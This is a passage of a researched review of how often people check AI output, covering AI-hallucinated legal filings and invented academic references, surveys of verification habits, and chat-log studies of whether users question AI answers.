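Williams, who works for a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, criticises court rules that rely on careful review. Williams argues that a reviewer can check commission errors against the record but can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle".

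The argument does not hold for every omission. Williams cites a New York judge who complained that AI-generated filings ignore binding decisions from the state's own appellate courts. The judge probably noticed because they already knew those decisions. Opposing lawyers also do their own research and may cite a case that the other side missed. This safeguard could weaken when both sides use AI, because similar tools may overlook the same case. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a dispute in which both sides used AI.

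In the experiment with physicians' replies to patients, omissions also did not appear harder to catch than false statements, though the experiment included only four errors. Williams's argument is more convincing when applied to reviewers who know little about the subject, because they have only the draft to rely on.

Williams also points out that lawyers are supposed to match their checking to a tool's weaknesses without knowing what those weaknesses are. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams attributes this to the policy's failure to specify how much verification the task required. The lawyer may instead have ignored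 the policy, in which case better evidence about the tool would not have helped.

### Careless people or unreliable AI

Some people blame these cases on carelessness and think AI only exposes people who would have done sloppy work anyway. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in about a minute, and many of the people in the database did not check.

Carelessness alone can't explain why the number of invented references rose so quickly. The number of untraceable references was stable for almost three years before AI chatbots became widely available, and researchers in many fields are unlikely to have suddenly become much less careful afterwards. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. But carelessness could explain which AI users end up with invented references in their work.

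The evidence is mixed on whether a few very careless authors are responsible for the fake references. If they were, the fakes should be concentrated in a few papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were untraceable. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a much smaller audit of 50 AI survey papers. Two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references, and 46 contained none. Even a wide spread would not rule out carelessness, because many authors may each be a little careless.

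Inexperience seems to matter too. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. In US courts, people representing themselves submit most of the filings that contain AI hallucinations, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that Willison quotes. Inexperience is different from carelessness, because someone who does not know the literature or the law finds AI output harder to verify and may try to check it but fail.

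The dispute is about how many errors careless lawyers would make without AI. They would seldom invent a case, but they might misdescribe a real one or rely on an outdated ruling. If AI mostly replaces such errors with invented citations, it makes carelessness easier to see without making legal work much worse.

Researchers could test whether carelessness or AI better explains the errors in legal briefs by comparing briefs that the same lawyers wrote before and after they started using AI. Reviewers who did not know which were which would check every citation, quotation and description of a case, and look for missing authorities. If the total number of errors stayed about the same, carelessness would be the better explanation. If it rose even among lawyers whose earlier briefs had few errors, AI would be a larger part of the explanation. Randomly assigning similar briefs to be written with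 or without AI would be a stronger test, because lawyers may start using AI when their workload grows, and the heavier workload could itself cause more errors.

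## Surveys and usage logs on whether people check

Court cases show that some people didn't check AI output properly, but not how common this is. To find out, researchers have surveyed people about their habits and, more recently, studied logs of conversations with AI.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The sample was representative of the population in age, gender, race, region and household income. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, had people describe in their own words whether they check AI results, and if so, why and how. They received 890 usable answers:

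| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "Always" | 13% |
| A general "yes" | 28% |
| Other answers that amounted to checking at least sometimes | 34% |
| Other answers that amounted to checking rarely or never | 6% |
| A general "no" | 18% |

Three quarters said they check at least sometimes, but few said they always do. Someone who says only that they check could mean every answer or one in ten.

A quarter of people said they compared the AI's answer with other sources, often through a search engine. Some opened the sources the AI had listed, and a few tried a second AI tool or asked an expert. About 11% checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. That would catch an address in "Health City" but not a wrong dose that looked plausible. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may skip checking when errors are hard to spot.

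Among people who didn't check, common reasons were that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, and that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. One person admitted never checking, "out of laziness". Others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool. The cost-benefit account predicts this, but people who stop checking lose their best way to find out whether their trust is justified.

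The survey may overstate how often people check. Just before this question, respondents saw a question about how often AI makes mistakes and a list of five common types of mistake, which may have prompted them to present themselves as careful.

### Why the figures differ between surveys

Other surveys report quite different rates. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI for *When Should I Trust This?* Only 39 said they never verify AI answers, 14 said they always do, and the rest, almost 95%, verify some of the time. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they cross-check AI output against external sources.

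The largest survey seems to contradict these results. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe their survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 66% of those who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), shows how often workers said they had done this and three other things:

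| At work, have you ever… | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Avoided revealing that you used AI | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Presented AI-generated content as your own | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| Made mistakes in your work due to AI | 25% | 31% | 56% |

The survey results are compatible because the same person can be counted in all of them. Someone who looks up most of an AI's claims but occasionally pastes in an answer unread would count both as checking "at least sometimes" and as having relied on output without evaluating it. None of these surveys measures the share of outputs that people check.

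The Melbourne survey also covered good habits, such as verifying output before using it and considering a tool's limitations. On average, only about half of workers said they did these things most of the time or always. According to the report, careless use may be more common than workers admitted, because people tend to give answers that make them look good.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

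Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about particular tasks instead of general habits. The 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, gave 936 examples of how they had used it. They said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

That figure covers more than checking, because Lee and colleagues' definition of critical thinking also includes setting goals, improving prompts and adjusting a draft's tone. Participants may also have reported more critical thinking because the researchers showed them examples of it beforehand.

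People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high. For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report critical thinking, with one more point corresponding to an increase from 60% to about 66%. The association was similar for confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

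These correlations don't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. People may be confident on tasks where the AI is reliable and checking is less worthwhile. General trust in AI was not significantly related to critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence on the particular task.

The workers also described what stopped them from thinking critically:

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it |
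|---|---|
| Trust in the AI and reliance on it | 83 |
| Difficulty improving the AI's response | 72 |
| Difficulty inspecting the response, for example without subject knowledge | 58 |
| A task that seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| Checking was not part of their job | 11 |

One worker saw that the AI's solution to a coding error was wrong but could not get the AI to stop recommending it.

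### Service workers and accountability

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six role-play experiments with 1,370 people to study why service workers fail to check AI content. In one, participants worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two contained errors. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

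People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. Those with higher scores were more likely to accept the false posts. The pattern was the same among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback, and years of retail experience made no significant difference. In another experiment, low accountability had the strongest link to complacency when people imagined both a complex task and a heavy workload.

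Le and Kunz's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that low accountability is the primary driver of complacency. Their main analyses appear to use how accountable people said they felt rather than which instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, as may have been true of the airline pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues. In the clothing-shop experiment, once complacency was accounted for, feeling less accountable had no significant link to accepting either false post. For the free-shipping post, the estimate of this remaining link was in the direction of rejecting the error, and it was larger than the estimated effect through complacency. People who accepted a false post may also have checked it and missed the error, rather than chosen not to check.

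### Hidden use of AI

When workers pass off AI material as their own, they also hide its source, which later reviewers need to know. An editor who knows that AI drafted a report might look up every reference, but one who thinks a trusted colleague wrote it may assume the references are real. Lockey and Gillespie, whose research receives funding from a partnership between their university and KPMG Australia, point out that hiding AI use makes AI errors harder to identify and correct.

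Concealment also makes errors harder to count, because hidden AI work distorts audits in the same way as unsigned AI code.

But the 55% who have presented AI content as their own include people who did it rarely, and some may have done it only in routine emails. The figure doesn't measure how much finished work has hidden AI content or how much of that content is wrong. Some people who hide their AI use may check more carefully, because an obvious mistake could expose them.

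Many workers who don't tell managers or clients about their AI use may not think of it as hiding anything. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) analyses conversations in which workers told an AI interviewer about such use. When AI changed how they did a task but not the result, they could describe the change as efficiency rather than concealment. They often limited their use of AI when a text had to sound like them or when they had to defend it as their own work. The workers were describing their own behaviour, and might have told a colleague something different.

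Relying on colleagues to check can create a similar gap. One marketer in Lee and colleagues' survey left checking AI-written campaigns to others on the team. This is reasonable if those colleagues know that nobody else is checking, but risky if they assume the marketer already checked the facts.

### What chat logs show

Usage logs avoid the problem of people exaggerating how careful they are. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI classifiers to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The behaviours included checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking the model to explain its reasoning.

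In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest:

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
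| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

When people wanted a finished product, they gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Across the whole sample, users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. Conversations that produced a finished product involved more refinement, so one might have expected more questioning in them.

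Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as if it needs no checking. This would fit Atlassian's experiment, in which reviewers flagged fewer flaws in a polished proposal. But the logs can't show the cause, because people ask for artifacts in different kinds of work. Someone designing a web page may have few facts to check, and someone who asks for code may test it by running it.

The sample also includes only conversations with several turns, so someone who copied Claude's first answer and left would not appear in it. The logs may therefore overstate how much people engage with Claude's output. Anthropic notes that its users that week were probably more comfortable with AI than the general population.

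### What surveys and logs miss

The checks people most often describe leave little or no trace in a chat log. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 of the 319 workers said they compared AI output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 said they looked at the sources the AI had cited. Anthropic's logs would not include a web search, a call to an expert or a mental comparison with what the user already knows. A low rate of fact-checking in the logs therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate in surveys.

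Logs can also record questions that do little to catch errors. For example, a user may ask why an answer is right and get a convincing explanation even though the answer is wrong.

Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often ignore clickable sources, and participants in the experiment with yes-or-no factual questions usually ignored them too. This suggests surveys may overstate how much people check, although experiment participants have less reason to be careful than people who must answer for their work.

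Even people who answer honestly can't report errors they never noticed, so the 56% of workers who said they had made mistakes because of AI include only those who discovered their mistakes. Unnoticed errors were common among the physicians in the simulated inbox and the programmers who wrote insecure code.

Even an accurate record of how often people check would not give the miss rate. If errors are equally common in the outputs people check and those they don't, the calculation is:

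miss rate = 100% − (share of outputs checked × share of errors that a check removes)

If people check 80% of outputs and each check removes 40% of the errors, the miss rate is 68%. Checking every output would lower it only to 60%, but checks that removed 80% of errors would lower it to 36% with no increase in checking. If people check mainly when something looks wrong, the remaining errors will tend to be those that look right.

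To measure both how often people check AI output and how often errors survive, researchers could recruit workers who agree to have their screens recorded and plant a few harmless errors in their AI output. The recordings would show which outputs people compared with a source, and the finished work would show which errors survived. Researchers could also ask the workers afterwards how often they had checked, then compare their answers with the recordings to see how accurate they were.
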